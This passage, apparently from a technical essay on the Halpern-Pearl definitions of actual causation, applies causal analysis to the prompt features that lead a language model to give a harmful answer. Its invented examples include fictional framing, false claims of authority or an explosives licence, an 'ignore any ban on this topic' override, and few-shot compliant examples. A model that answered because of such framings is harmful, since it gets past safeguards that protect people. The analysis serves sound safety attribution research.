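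For Billy's throw, the matching choice is to put ST in W and set it to 0. AC2(a) holds again, since without Suzy's throw the bottle shatters only if Billy throws. But AC2(bᵘ) also requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and BH is restored to its actual value of 0. Neither rock hits in that case, so the bottle doesn't shatter and AC2(bᵘ) fails.

No other choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause. His throw affects the bottle only through BH, so BH has to be in Z. His throw also makes no difference unless SH is 0, so W has to set SH to 0, either directly or by setting ST to 0. Restoring BH to 0 then always leaves the bottle whole. The original definition also excludes Billy's throw, because this argument sets all the variables in W, not just a subset.

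Halpern and Pearl knew in 2001 that holding W at its actual values would make AC2(b) unnecessary. They decided against it because some genuine causes pass the test only when W takes other values, as with the lightning when either source of fire was enough. The modified definition includes the restriction anyway and counts the lightning as part of a cause. Pearl had earlier made a similar distinction, using "contributory cause" for an event that makes a difference only when other variables take values they did not actually have.

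### The Hopkins-Pearl case

Hopkins and Pearl found an example that the original definition gets wrong. A prisoner can die in two ways: B shoots him with a gun that A loaded, or C shoots him with a gun that C loaded himself. The equation is

D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C.

In fact, A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does, so A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. C's shot kills the prisoner. A's loading has nothing to do with the death, because nobody fires that gun.

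Under the original definition, though, A = 1 is a cause. We put B and C in W and set B to 1 and C to 0, so that B shoots and C doesn't. The prisoner's death then depends on whether A loaded the gun, which satisfies AC2(a). With A = 1 the prisoner dies, which satisfies AC2(b). In effect, A counts as a cause because loading the gun would have mattered if B had shot the prisoner instead of C.

The updated definition prevents this by testing parts of W. If we keep A at 1 and impose only C = 0, then B stays at its actual value of 0 and the prisoner lives, so AC2(bᵘ) fails. No other W would help, because the death depends on A only when B is 1 and C is 0. The modified definition excludes A = 1 more directly, because it doesn't let us hold B at 1 or C at 0, and so changing A never saves the prisoner. C = 1 is a but-for cause.

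The same structure could arise in a prompt. Suppose a model answers a harmful request if the user either claims to be a doctor and gives a licence number, or adds a fictional framing. A user claims to be a doctor, gives no number and adds a fictional framing, and the model answers. The original definition would count the claim as a cause of the harmful answer, even though the model answered only because of the fictional framing.

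Adding a mediator can also correct the original definition's verdict. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of a lock in Utrecht that an operator opens for migrating fish. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to raise the alert. Suppose the electricity and the public fail but the operator does not. This has the same structure as the Hopkins-Pearl case, and the original definition counts the public's failure as a cause of the lock staying shut. If we add a variable for "the alert fails", which was actually 0, then AC2(b) requires us to consider restoring it to 0. The lock then opens, so the public's failure is no longer a cause. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) had already argued that extra variables might make the 2005 change unnecessary.

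Relying on mediators is risky when we can't see inside the system, because two models that give the same output for every input can imply different causes. Caltais and colleagues proved that the modified definition avoids this problem for fault trees, which use only "and" and "or". Which basic failures it counts as causes depends only on which combinations of them make the system fail, not on the variables in between. This doesn't hold in the rock-throwing example because the equation for BH contains "not", so the modified definition needs the mediators to distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

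### How the definitions relate

Halpern proved in 2015 that any single event that is a but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions. This follows from taking W to be empty, which makes AC2(a) the but-for test. The second test then holds automatically, because keeping X at its actual value and restoring other variables to theirs changes nothing.

The second result is that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause by itself under the other two. Suppose X₁ and X₂ together are a cause under the modified definition. To show that X₁ is a cause under the original one, we add X₂ to W and set it to the changed value it had in the witness. Changing X₁ as well then prevents the outcome, so AC2(a) holds. If X₁ keeps its actual value, the outcome must still happen, because otherwise changing X₂ alone would have prevented it and AC3 would have excluded X₁ from the cause. For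 the same reason, the outcome must still happen when we restore other variables to their actual values. The argument extends to larger sets and to the updated definition. In the fire that needed only one source, the lightning is part of a cause under the modified definition, so it is a cause under the other two.

The reverse does not hold, because in the Hopkins-Pearl case loading the unfired gun is a cause under the original definition but not even part of one under the modified definition. By another theorem, which Caltais and colleagues take from Halpern's 2016 book, any part of a cause under the updated definition is also a cause under the original one. So if we count parts of causes, the most events qualify under the original definition and the fewest under the modified definition.

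The definitions also differ in how many events a cause can contain. Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and separately Hopkins, proved that a cause under the original definition is always a single event. Halpern and Pearl claimed in 2005 that this was still true of the updated definition, but Halpern showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that it was not. The error mattered little in practice because every example in the literature at the time had a single-event cause. Under the modified definition, causes with more than one event are common, because every case of simple overdetermination produces one.

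### Choosing a definition

No theorem shows that any of these definitions is the right one. Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of "no way to argue convincingly" that a definition is right, and that the most anyone could do was show that it is useful. The evidence for a definition is mainly how well its verdicts match people's judgments about examples, and those judgments don't always favour one definition. In the forest fire example, Halpern sees an advantage in the earlier definitions because the lightning is a cause outright under them, and in the modified one because it distinguishes a fire that needed both sources from a fire that needed only one.

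According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), the Halpern-Pearl definitions remain the most influential account of actual causation, although researchers still propose alternatives and find counterexamples. Some argue that no single definition will ever cover every use of the word "cause". *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that Halpern's modified definition lacks a separate requirement that a cause help guarantee the outcome. Sander Beckers has proposed an alternative with such a requirement, under which a cause must be a necessary member of a set of events that is sufficient for the outcome.

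*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the modified definition because it avoids known problems with preemption and spurious causes and is easier to compute than the earlier versions. The modified definition also suits prompts because an investigator only has to justify holding variables at their actual values. From here on, "actual cause" means a cause under the modified definition.

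## Where the two methods agree and where they differ

In the running example, the irreducible edits and the actual causes of the harmful answer are the same two sets, {R} and {P, S}. In every flat model, the actual causes are exactly the irreducible edits. The two methods can give different results only if the causal model also describes what happens between the prompt and the answer.

### Why they agree in a flat model

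A flat model treats the language model as a function that turns a prompt into an answer. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes language models this way when they run at temperature zero, a setting that removes nearly all randomness from their output. We divide the prompt into features that we can remove without altering the rest. Chockler and Halpern call such variables causally independent, meaning that setting some of them never changes the values of the others.

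Let E be a set of features in a prompt that produced a harmful answer. As before, N is the set of all features in the prompt, and H(N∖E) is the outcome after someone removes E. The proof that E is an actual cause exactly when it is an irreducible edit has four steps:

1. AC1 requires that the features were present and that the harm occurred. Both are true by assumption.
2. AC2 lets us hold other features at their actual values while we change E. In a flat model, they would have kept those values anyway, because changing E does not affect them. Holding them fixed therefore makes no difference to the answer. (Holding H itself at 1 is no use, since the harm could then never disappear.)
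3. AC2 now asks only whether some change to E removes the harm. If removing just some members of E were enough, those members would meet AC2 without the others, and AC3 would exclude E. So the change must remove all of E, which means that H(N∖E) = 0.
4. AC3 requires that no smaller part of E meets AC2. By step 2, this means that H(N∖D) = 1 for every proper subset D of E.

Steps 3 and 4 establish the two conditions for an irreducible edit. Conversely, an irreducible edit meets AC2 with nothing held fixed, and it meets AC3 because no smaller removal prevents the harm.

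The proof assumes that both methods consider the same changes. Suppose the causal model includes a variable for a safety warning that the prompt lacks. The absence of the warning could then be an actual cause, and the matching edit would add the warning. A search that only deletes text would not find that edit.

The proof does not assume that adding features always makes harm more likely, an assumption that real systems can violate. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example in which a classifier labelled a small patch of a photograph as a ladybug. With a few more pixels from the photograph added, it labelled the image as a newt, but it labelled the whole photograph correctly. If prompts behave like this, removing one sentence might stop the harm and removing a second might bring it back. We therefore have to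 test every smaller set of changes, not just those with one change fewer, to confirm that an edit is irreducible.

Kelly and Chockler also state a version of the equivalence, but its wording seems to be wrong. They define a sufficient explanation, or SCSE, as a minimal set of pixels that produces the classifier's label when everything else is masked. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the label when everything else is visible, so it is the pixel version of an irreducible edit. Their Lemma 4.7 equates actual causes with SCSEs and with contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can change the label when altered. In the running example, the actual causes and the contrastive explanations are {R} and {P, S}, but the minimal sufficient sets are {R, P} and {R, S}. For the original input, the lemma is correct only if we replace "SCSEs"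 with "necessary explanations".

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proves a lemma that may explain the slip. By this lemma, a sufficient set corresponds to an actual cause of a different outcome, which is that the fully masked image does not get the label. For prompts, the equivalent outcome is that an empty prompt produces no harmful answer. One actual cause of this is the absence of both R and P, and another is the absence of both R and S.

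### What this means for overdetermination

The smallest edit in the running example is {R}. Actual causation also identifies the fictional framing and the claim of authority, but it adds nothing to the full list of irreducible edits, which already includes {P, S}. For a flat model, that list gives every actual cause among the prompt features.

Like the lightning and the match, P and S are each causes on their own under the original and updated definitions, because the answer depends on P once we set S to 0, and on S once we set P to 0. All three definitions therefore give the same list of contributing features, as long as we count parts of causes. The modified definition and the irreducible edits also show which features have to be removed together to stop the harm. Removing R alone is enough, but P and S must both be removed.

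A full list of minimal causes often has more than one entry. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* reports experiments on neural networks with yes-or-no inputs, in which 68.7% of cases had more than one minimal cause. Finding only the smallest edit in those cases would have missed at least one cause.

Getting the full list can take a lot of testing. If a prompt contains four appeals that would each be enough, we have to remove all four to stop the harm without touching the request. None of the 14 ways to remove one, two or three of them has any effect. A search that stops at pairs, or runs out of time first, will miss the set of four. Defining the goal as finding actual causes doesn't reduce the testing, because in a flat model we would still need to test the same sets. Mueller similarly argues that, because redundancy is common in neural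 networks, methods that rely on removing components probably miss more of the relevant ones than researchers expect.

The two methods are equivalent in flat models, so they share the same weaknesses there. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given him nothing, changing her dose alone would have saved him, so Julie alone is the cause. But if the least she could have given was half a dose, saving Bob would have required changing both doses, so Jane is part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on Julie's other options.

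The same problem can arise when a prompt combines a strong appeal with a weak one. Suppose the harm stops if we delete the strong appeal but continues if we only tone it down. An investigator who deletes text will find that the strong appeal is the only cause. One who tones text down may find that the harm stops only when the weak appeal is toned down too, and will count both appeals as part of the cause. Switching from irreducible edits to actual causes does not resolve this disagreement.

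### When one feature preempts another

Now suppose the framing preempts the claim, as in the layered model with blocking, where F = P, A = S ∧ ¬F and H = R ∧ (F ∨ A). F means that the language model accepts the request as fiction, and A means that it accepts the request on the user's authority.

R is a but-for cause here as well, so we keep it in place and look only at P and S. The last equation then becomes H = F ∨ A. The following interventions show how the model behaves when both features were originally present:

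| Intervention | F | A | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove P and S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove P and hold A at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing P or S alone does not prevent the harm, so neither is a but-for cause. Removing both prevents it, so {P, S} is an irreducible edit. A complete edit search therefore implicates the framing and the claim equally, even though the claim did not contribute to the harm.

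Under the modified definition, P = 1 is an actual cause by itself, but S is not. A was actually 0, so we may hold it at 0 while we remove P, and the harm then disappears. Removing S could matter only if F were 0, but F was actually 1, so we can't hold it at 0. As with Billy's throw, AC3 also keeps S out of any larger cause, because the harm disappears only if we change R, P or F, and each of these is already a cause by itself.

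Removing only the framing would not stop the harm, because the claim of authority would then cause it instead. The irreducible edit {P, S} is therefore a better guide to a repair, although the actual cause better explains how the answer came about.

The table below compares the methods, all of which also identify R as a cause. The verdicts follow from the equations rather than from tests on a language model. In the layered model of overdetermination, A = S, so both routes are open at once.

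| Method | P and S overdetermine the harm | P preempts S |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | Neither | Neither |
| Smallest edit, counted in features | Neither | Neither |
| Full list of irreducible edits | P and S together | P and S together |
| Modified definition, flat model | P and S together | P and S together |
| Modified definition, layered model | P and S together | P alone |
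| Original and updated definitions, flat model | P and S, each individually | P and S, each individually |
| Original and updated definitions, layered model | P and S, each individually | P alone |

Under both the original and updated definitions, S is not a cause in the layered model, for the same reason that Billy's throw is not a cause. F and A take the place of the two hits.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a case with the same structure. A fictional bank checks men's credit scores and rejects all other applicants without checking theirs. It rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. The bank would still have rejected her if she had been a man with the same score, because she would have failed the check, or a woman with a better score, because it would not have checked. Changing only her gender or only her score would therefore not have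 changed the decision, so the irreducible edit is to change both.

But Alice did not fail a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If we hold that fixed and change only her gender, she gets the loan. Her gender is therefore an actual cause of the rejection, and her credit score is not part of any cause. The irreducible edit correctly describes what it would have taken for Alice to get the loan, but it would be misleading evidence in a discrimination case because it suggests that her credit score played a part.

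### What the causal model must contain

The bank's records would show whether anyone had checked Alice's credit. An investigator needs a similar record for a language model, because the modified definition can improve on a complete edit search only if the causal model contains mediators that record which route was active.

The two layered models give the same answer to every prompt, so prompts and answers alone can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination. We can tell them apart by the value of A, which is 0 if the framing blocked the claim and 1 if it did not.

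Adding a mediator matters only if holding it fixed makes a difference, which is possible only if changing the suspected cause would also have changed the mediator. Removing P switches A from 0 to 1 in the blocking case, but leaves A at 1 when both routes are open. This suggests a practical test, provided that we can observe A. We remove the framing, run the prompt again, and check whether the model has started to accept the request on the user's authority. If it has, the framing was blocking the claim.

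In this example, we would not need to control A directly. S affects the answer only through A, so removing S together with P keeps A at 0. An investigator who has deleted both features has already run the decisive experiment, but still needs to know that A was also 0 in the original run, so deleting S only kept A at its original value.

### Mistaking a mediator for a separate feature

Some mediators are visible in the prompt, because the model's earlier replies in a conversation become part of the prompt for its later ones. Suppose a user proposes a fictional story (U), the model agrees to play along (M), and either message is enough to get a harmful answer (H) to the user's next request. If the model agreed only because of the user's proposal, the equations are M = U and H = U ∨ M.

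Deleting only the proposal (U) or only the model's reply (M) still leaves a harmful answer. The flat analysis treats the two messages as independent, so its irreducible edit is {U, M}. But if we delete U and let the model write a new reply, the agreement disappears and so does the harm. U is therefore a but-for cause, AC3 excludes {U, M}, and M is not part of any cause. The flat analysis includes M because it leaves out M's dependence on U.

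Such mistakes can be common. In a case study of a U.S. food assistance programme, *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* found that ignoring the links between input features more than doubled the median number of reported causes. Of those causes, 14.9% were spurious according to the full causal model. Editing a transcript as if its messages were independent is the same kind of simplification, though the effect may be larger or smaller for prompts.

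### Evidence for the mediators

The choice of mediators can also change what counts as a cause, even when the events being modeled stay the same. Halpern shows this with the forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started. Let B be 1 if someone dropped a match and no lightning struck, and write the equation for the fire as FF = L ∨ B. Lightning did strike, so B was 0. If we hold B at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire. The lightning is now an actual cause by itself, and the match is not even part of one.

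Halpern also considers a model with three extra variables, for a fire started by lightning only, by the match only and by both. In that model, the lightning and the match are each actual causes by themselves. He considers it an advantage that the verdict can change with the choice of variables, because the variables show which details we care about. If we care how the fire started, it is reasonable for the verdict to depend on that.

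The flexibility is more troubling when people are trying to avoid blame. Suppose again that a developer wrote the fictional framing and a user added the claim of authority. The user could define Q = S ∧ ¬P, meaning "the claim is present without the framing", and write H = R ∧ (P ∨ Q). With Q held at its actual value of 0, the framing is an actual cause and the claim is not. The developer could define P ∧ ¬S instead and get the opposite result, even though both models correctly predict the answer to every prompt.

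Q has the same value as A in the causal model with blocking, since F = P. But A represents something that did or did not happen inside the system, and evidence could show that the causal model is wrong about it. Q only redescribes the prompt, so its value doesn't show whether the language model ignored the claim.

Dyrkolbotn summarises his rule for such cases as "preemption requires proof". The rule treats a feature as a cause if it would have been a but-for cause had some of the known causes been different, unless another variable, which is not itself a cause, shows that something blocked it. In the model with blocking, A = 0 is that evidence. To apply the rule to prompts, we would also have to require that the evidence come from observing the system, since Q would otherwise pass.

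Dyrkolbotn also objects to how the modified definition handles preemption. When we hold "Billy's rock does not hit" fixed and remove Suzy's throw, we imagine Billy missing an intact bottle, which the causal model's equations rule out. The equivalent for a prompt is a run in which the framing is gone but the language model still does not accept the claim of authority. This is less of a problem for neural networks than in the rock example, because researchers can sometimes create such a state by activation patching, which replaces some of the network's internal activations with those from another run.

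Without evidence of blocking, Dyrkolbotn's rule gives us no reason to rule out the claim of authority as part of a cause. We should then use the flat model, in which the framing and the claim are both part of a cause.

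## Cases where the Halpern-Pearl verdict is wrong or disputed

Holding a mediator at its actual value lets us identify a framing as a cause when it preempted a claim of authority. In other cases, the same step counts a feature as a cause even though it seems to have contributed nothing. The best-known examples involve trains, poison and elections, but each has a counterpart in prompts. The prompts below are invented, and the verdicts on them follow from the equations.

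We again judge the verdicts by what most people would say, although many of the standard examples have no agreed answer, as Beckers (2026) notes in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*. He also shows that the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther proposed seven definitions of causation and, while doing so, changed their minds about what separates two of these examples.

### An instruction that only selects the route

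An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have anyway. According to Beckers, the majority view is that flipping the switch did not cause the arrival.

Now suppose a prompt contains a harmful request (R) and an instruction to answer in French (L). Without the instruction, the model would give an equally harmful answer in English. Let FR and EN stand for a harmful answer in each language:

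FR = R ∧ L, EN = R ∧ ¬L, H = FR ∨ EN.

With both features present, FR is 1 and EN is 0. Deleting L changes only the language of the answer, so the only irreducible edit is {R}. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, however, we may hold EN at its actual value of 0 while we delete L. Neither language then produces a harmful answer, so L is an actual cause of the harm under all three versions of the definition.

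The edit search seems to give the right verdict and the Halpern-Pearl definition the wrong one, at least if the two answers are equally harmful. If the model would have refused in English, L would be a but-for cause and not just a switch.

Some people would defend the Halpern-Pearl verdict. Dyrkolbotn imagines a man who always votes the opposite way to someone else. The other person votes for Trump, but if they hadn't, the man would have. Dyrkolbotn finds it unclear whether the other person's vote helped Trump win, but accepts the Halpern-Pearl verdict that it did.

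The verdict also depends on which variables describe the route. Halpern points out that if a single variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause under any of the three versions. We could likewise replace FR and EN with one variable for the language of the answer. The harm occurs whichever value that variable takes, so holding it fixed can't make the harm depend on L. L is therefore a cause when we use two variables but not when we use one, even though the second variable adds no information about the language model.

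### A feature that cancels its own threat

In another case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an accomplice then adds poison. The two only want to look as if they have foiled an attack, so the accomplice would not have added the poison without the antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and lives. Philosophers call this structure a short circuit. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, say that most people, though by no means all, deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival.

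For a prompt version, imagine a user who words a harmful request to avoid every term that would trigger a safety check. The user also writes "I hold an explosives licence" (C). The word "explosives" triggers the check (K), and the licence satisfies it. The equations are

K = C, H = R ∧ (¬K ∨ C).

If we delete the claim about the licence (C), the check (K) never runs and the model still gives the harmful answer. The only irreducible edit is again {R}. But if we hold K at 1 and delete C, the check runs with nothing to satisfy it, and the model refuses. C is therefore an actual cause under all three versions. This seems wrong, because the claim only satisfied a check that it had triggered.

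This is difficult to fix without getting preemption cases wrong. Let N mean "no check runs", so that N = ¬C and H = R ∧ (C ∨ N). In the earlier example, the fictional framing (P) blocked a claim of authority. If we treat that claim as a permanent part of the background, the model accepts the request on authority (A) exactly when the framing is absent, so A = ¬P and H = R ∧ (P ∨ A). These are the same equations with different letters. We want to call the framing a cause and the licence not a cause, but no definition that uses only the equations can give both answers. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism.

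### A jailbreak against a ban that was not there

The same problem affects overdetermination. In a case known as bogus prevention, an assassin decides not to poison the coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. This equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire that needed only one source, but most people would say that the antidote did nothing.

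In the prompt version, the user writes "ignore any ban on this topic" (J), but the app's standing instructions contain no ban (G = 0). The equation is H = R ∧ (¬G ∨ J). Under the original and updated definitions, J is a cause of the harmful answer, because the answer would depend on J if there were a ban. Under the modified definition, J = 1 is only part of a cause, together with G = 0. Halpern finds the corresponding verdict about the antidote "not so unreasonable", but accepts that intuitions may differ.

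A search that can only delete text would find just {R}. A search that can also add text would find a second irreducible edit, which deletes J and inserts a ban. The deletion search seems to give the better answer, since the original prompt had no ban for J to overcome.

Adding a mediator helps here. Let O be 1 if the language model sets aside a ban, so that O = G ∧ J and H = R ∧ (¬G ∨ O). We know O was 0 without looking inside the language model, because there was no ban to set aside. If we hold O at 0 and add a ban, the language model refuses, so the absence of a ban is now a cause by itself. AC3 then keeps J out of any larger cause. Under the original and updated definitions, J is also not a cause in this causal model, for the same reason that Billy's throw is not.

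### The odd one out and the losing side

Brad Weslake's lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches match:

(A = B) ∨ (B = C) ∨ (A = C).

A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, and A seems irrelevant.

Suppose a model answers a request (R) for dangerous drug doses if at least two of three parts of the prompt agree on the user's profession. The user's profile (A) says nurse, while a system note (B) and the user's message (C) both say doctor. Changing either B or C to "pharmacist" would stop the harm, so the irreducible edits are {R}, {B} and {C}. The modified definition gives the same three causes. But under the original and updated definitions, A is also a cause, because if B had said nurse too, the answer would have depended on A.

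The modified definition does better here because it doesn't let us change the system note when testing the profile. But Halpern also describes a lamp that is on whenever at least one of the three positions is unused. That rule gives the same results as Weslake's, since three switches leave a position unused exactly when two of them match. Under this description, it seems reasonable to call A a cause, because A helped to leave position 0 unused. The modified definition also counts A as a cause once we add a variable for each position that records whether it is unused. If a model refuses only when it sees all three professions in the prompt, the profile may have contributed after all.

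Jonathan Livengood's voting case exposes a worse error in the earlier definitions. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. The original and updated definitions count each of A's 17 voters as a cause of the victory and neither of B's. But if we add a third candidate who receives no votes, the definitions also count B's two voters as causes of A's victory. This is because the result would be 9-2-8 if eight of A's voters moved to the third candidate. A's victory would then depend on each of B's voters staying with B, since A and the third candidate would tie at 9 if either one moved to the third candidate.

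A prompt with 19 worked examples could have the same structure. An assistant complies with a harmful request in 17 of them and refuses in two. It could also have changed the subject, but it never does. Suppose the model imitates the most common response and refuses if there is a tie. The original and updated definitions then count the two refusals as causes of the harmful answer. This verdict is plainly wrong, and an investigator who believed it might delete the only examples that discouraged harm.

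The modified definition avoids this error. Turning eight compliant examples into refusals would leave 9 compliant examples and 10 refusals, while turning seven would leave 10 and 9. Every set of eight compliant examples is therefore a cause, and the refusals are not part of any cause. The irreducible edits are these sets and {R} itself. There are 24,310 ways to choose eight examples from 17, so reporting only the smallest edit, {R}, would omit 24,310 others. If we could only delete examples, we would have to delete 15 compliant ones to reach a tie.

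The modified definition can also fail to count a feature as a cause even though it seems to matter. In Halpern's version of a puzzle by Clark Glymour and colleagues, five people vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they go. Halpern thinks both of the first two votes are causes, but under the modified definition only the first is. Had the second person voted to stay, the second rule would have applied and they would still have gone. Adding variables to the model that record which rule applied makes both votes causes.

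### Discounting abnormal witnesses

Halpern and Hitchcock propose to fix the verdicts in several of these cases by considering what is normal. They rank the possible combinations of values, which they call worlds, from more to less normal, though some pairs may be incomparable. "Normal" can mean common or in line with a moral, legal or technical rule. A witness then counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one.

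This gives the expected answers about the bodyguards. In bogus prevention, the witness is a world where someone poisons the coffee, which is not at least as normal as the actual world. In the short circuit, the witness is a world where the accomplice adds poison even though there is no antidote, which contradicts the story. Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to grade causes, so an event is more of a cause if its best witness is more normal. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if it broke a rule.

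One objection is that causation would become subjective, because people disagree about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the structural equations remain objective once we have chosen suitable variables. They see no reason to expect actual causation to be free of values, because it is a more specialised idea that people use to assign responsibility after the fact. They add that a lawyer who called something normal would have to argue for that choice.

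Another difficulty is that harm often occurs when something abnormal has already happened. Halpern and Hitchcock had used normality to handle a version of the train story with a variable for whether each track is blocked. Under the original and updated definitions, the switch is a cause of the train's arrival because there is a witness in which the other track is blocked. Normality rules out this witness because it is less normal than what happened. Halpern reports that Schumacher then asked about a case where both tracks are blocked and the train does not arrive. The witness is now a world where the other track is clear, which is more normal than what happened, so the switch counts as a cause of the train's failure to arrive.

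The prompt version is a realistic kind of accident. Suppose each language has its own output filter, and both filters are down. Let DF and DE mean that the French and English filters are down:

H = R ∧ ((L ∧ DF) ∨ (¬L ∧ DE)).

L is a cause under the original or updated definition if we imagine that the English filter works. A working filter is normal, so the ranking does not exclude this witness, even though the instruction to answer in French made no difference.

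Halpern replies that the modified definition avoids the problem. DE was actually 1, so we can't hold it at 0 when we test L alone, and L is not a cause by itself. That is correct, but L is still part of a cause. Deleting L and repairing the English filter would together prevent the harm, and neither change would be enough alone. L = 1 and DE = 1 are therefore a cause together, as are the switch and the other track in the train story. The problem remains if we count parts of causes, which we must do to handle overdetermination. It doesn't arise if we search only over edits to the prompt, because those edits can't repair a filter.

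Considering normality can also fail to rule out a jailbreak as a cause when it targets a ban that the prompt doesn't contain. If apps of this kind usually have no ban, the witness, a world with a ban and no jailbreak, is unusual and we can discount it. But if the developer left the ban out by mistake, that world is more normal than the actual one in both respects, so the jailbreak remains a cause under the earlier definitions and part of one under the modified definition.

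If we apply normality too strictly, we also lose genuine cases of preemption. When separate variables record whether the train went down each track, Halpern uses normality to reject the switch as a cause, because it would be abnormal for the train not to take the left track when the switch is set to the left. But the witness for Suzy's throw also violates the equations, as Dyrkolbotn objected, and so does the witness for the fictional framing. To keep these verdicts, we would have to argue that Billy missing an intact bottle, or the user's authority having no effect on the model, is less abnormal than a train not following its switch.

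Beckers describes a related problem for Andreas and Günther, whose recent definitions include a similar condition. In one story, a trainee assassin shoots and kills a victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not. In another, a trainee surgeon saves a patient, and a supervisor would have operated if the trainee had not. The two stories have the same equations, and the trainee seems to be a cause in both. But because a surgeon's readiness to operate is morally normal and an assassin's readiness to kill is not, Andreas and Günther's condition implies that the trainee assassin caused the death but the trainee surgeon did not cause the survival.

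### Requiring a cause to produce the outcome

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, try to distinguish switches from preemption without using normality. They add production to dependence, which means that a cause must also transmit its influence to the outcome through a chain of intermediate events. They were trying to improve on two earlier definitions that use production.

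Both build on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) states the test in terms of structural equations. An event directly causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual facts that guarantees the outcome through the outcome's own equation, and the set without that event would not. An event can also cause an outcome through a chain of direct causes.

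The definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens requires an event to pass the NESS test and adds the condition that its alternative must not pass the test for the same outcome. This correctly rules out the instruction to answer in French as a cause, because the instruction leads to harm through FR but its absence would have led to harm through EN. The condition also rules out the fictional framing that preempted a claim of authority, because its absence would have led to harm by letting the model consider the claim.

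Under Beckers's later counterfactual NESS (CNESS) definition, an event is a cause if it leads to the outcome along some path and its alternative would not do so along that path or any part of it. The framing now counts as a cause, because its absence would have led to harm by a different path. Unfortunately, the same is true of the instruction to answer in French, so this switch counts as a cause again.

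Lee and Bareinboim compare these definitions with their own on three kinds of case:

| Definition | Switch | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern-Pearl, all versions | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Beckers and Vennekens (2018) | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Beckers's CNESS definition | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Beckers's nondeterministic definition (2025) | Wrong | Right | Right |
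| Productive definition | Right | Right | Right |

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition handles overdetermination only by counting the features together as a cause. The formula tested for Beckers and Vennekens is their simpler one, and their 2018 paper also used the timing of events to handle preemption. Under the fourth definition, from Beckers's *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in some simplified version of the causal model. Lee and Bareinboim show that the switch qualifies as a cause once we simplify the model by removing the arrow from the unused route.

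Under the productive definition, X = x is a cause of an outcome if we can find an alternative value x′ and a set W of other variables that meet three conditions. W may contain only variables that would keep their actual values if X changed to x′, but we may set those variables to any values.

- Dependence: setting X to x′ and W to the chosen values prevents the outcome, and no smaller set of these variables could prevent it, even with different values for those in W.
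- Production: some path leads from X to the outcome without passing through W. Every variable along it changes when we make these changes, and each is itself a cause of the outcome.
- Asymmetry: if X had been x′, then x′ would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

In the switch case, changing L changes both FR and EN, so we can't put either in W. We could put R in W, but removing R prevents the harm without any change to L. L therefore fails the first condition. The licence fails in the same way, because deleting it changes whether the check runs.

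When the framing preempts the claim of authority, deleting the framing (P) does not change the claim (S), so we may put S in W and set it to 0. Deleting both prevents the harm, but deleting only one does not. P meets the second condition because its path runs through the model's acceptance of the request as fiction, which changes when P is deleted. P also meets the third condition because, if P had been absent, adding it could not have prevented the harm. S fails the second condition because its only path runs through the model's acceptance of the user's authority, which was 0 and stays 0.

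The definition gives these answers only if the causal model contains enough detail. Lee and Bareinboim argue that when the model has no intermediate variables, any definition that rejects switches must also reject preemption. They write preemption as Y = X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X), where B is a backup that acts only if X does not. If the backup is always ready, this becomes Y = X ∨ ¬X. A switch has the same equation once we remove the variables for its two routes, so the equation alone can't distinguish the two cases.

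The argument assumes that B is fixed background. If B is a variable that we can change, the equation is logically the same as Y = X ∨ B. This is overdetermination, and X and B are both causes under the productive definition. Intermediate variables are not enough by themselves either. If we treat the claim of authority in the layered model of the prompt as background instead of as a feature, deleting the framing changes every mediator. There is then no useful variable to put in W, and the framing is no longer a cause. To get the right verdict on preemption, we need to represent both the active route and the backup route.

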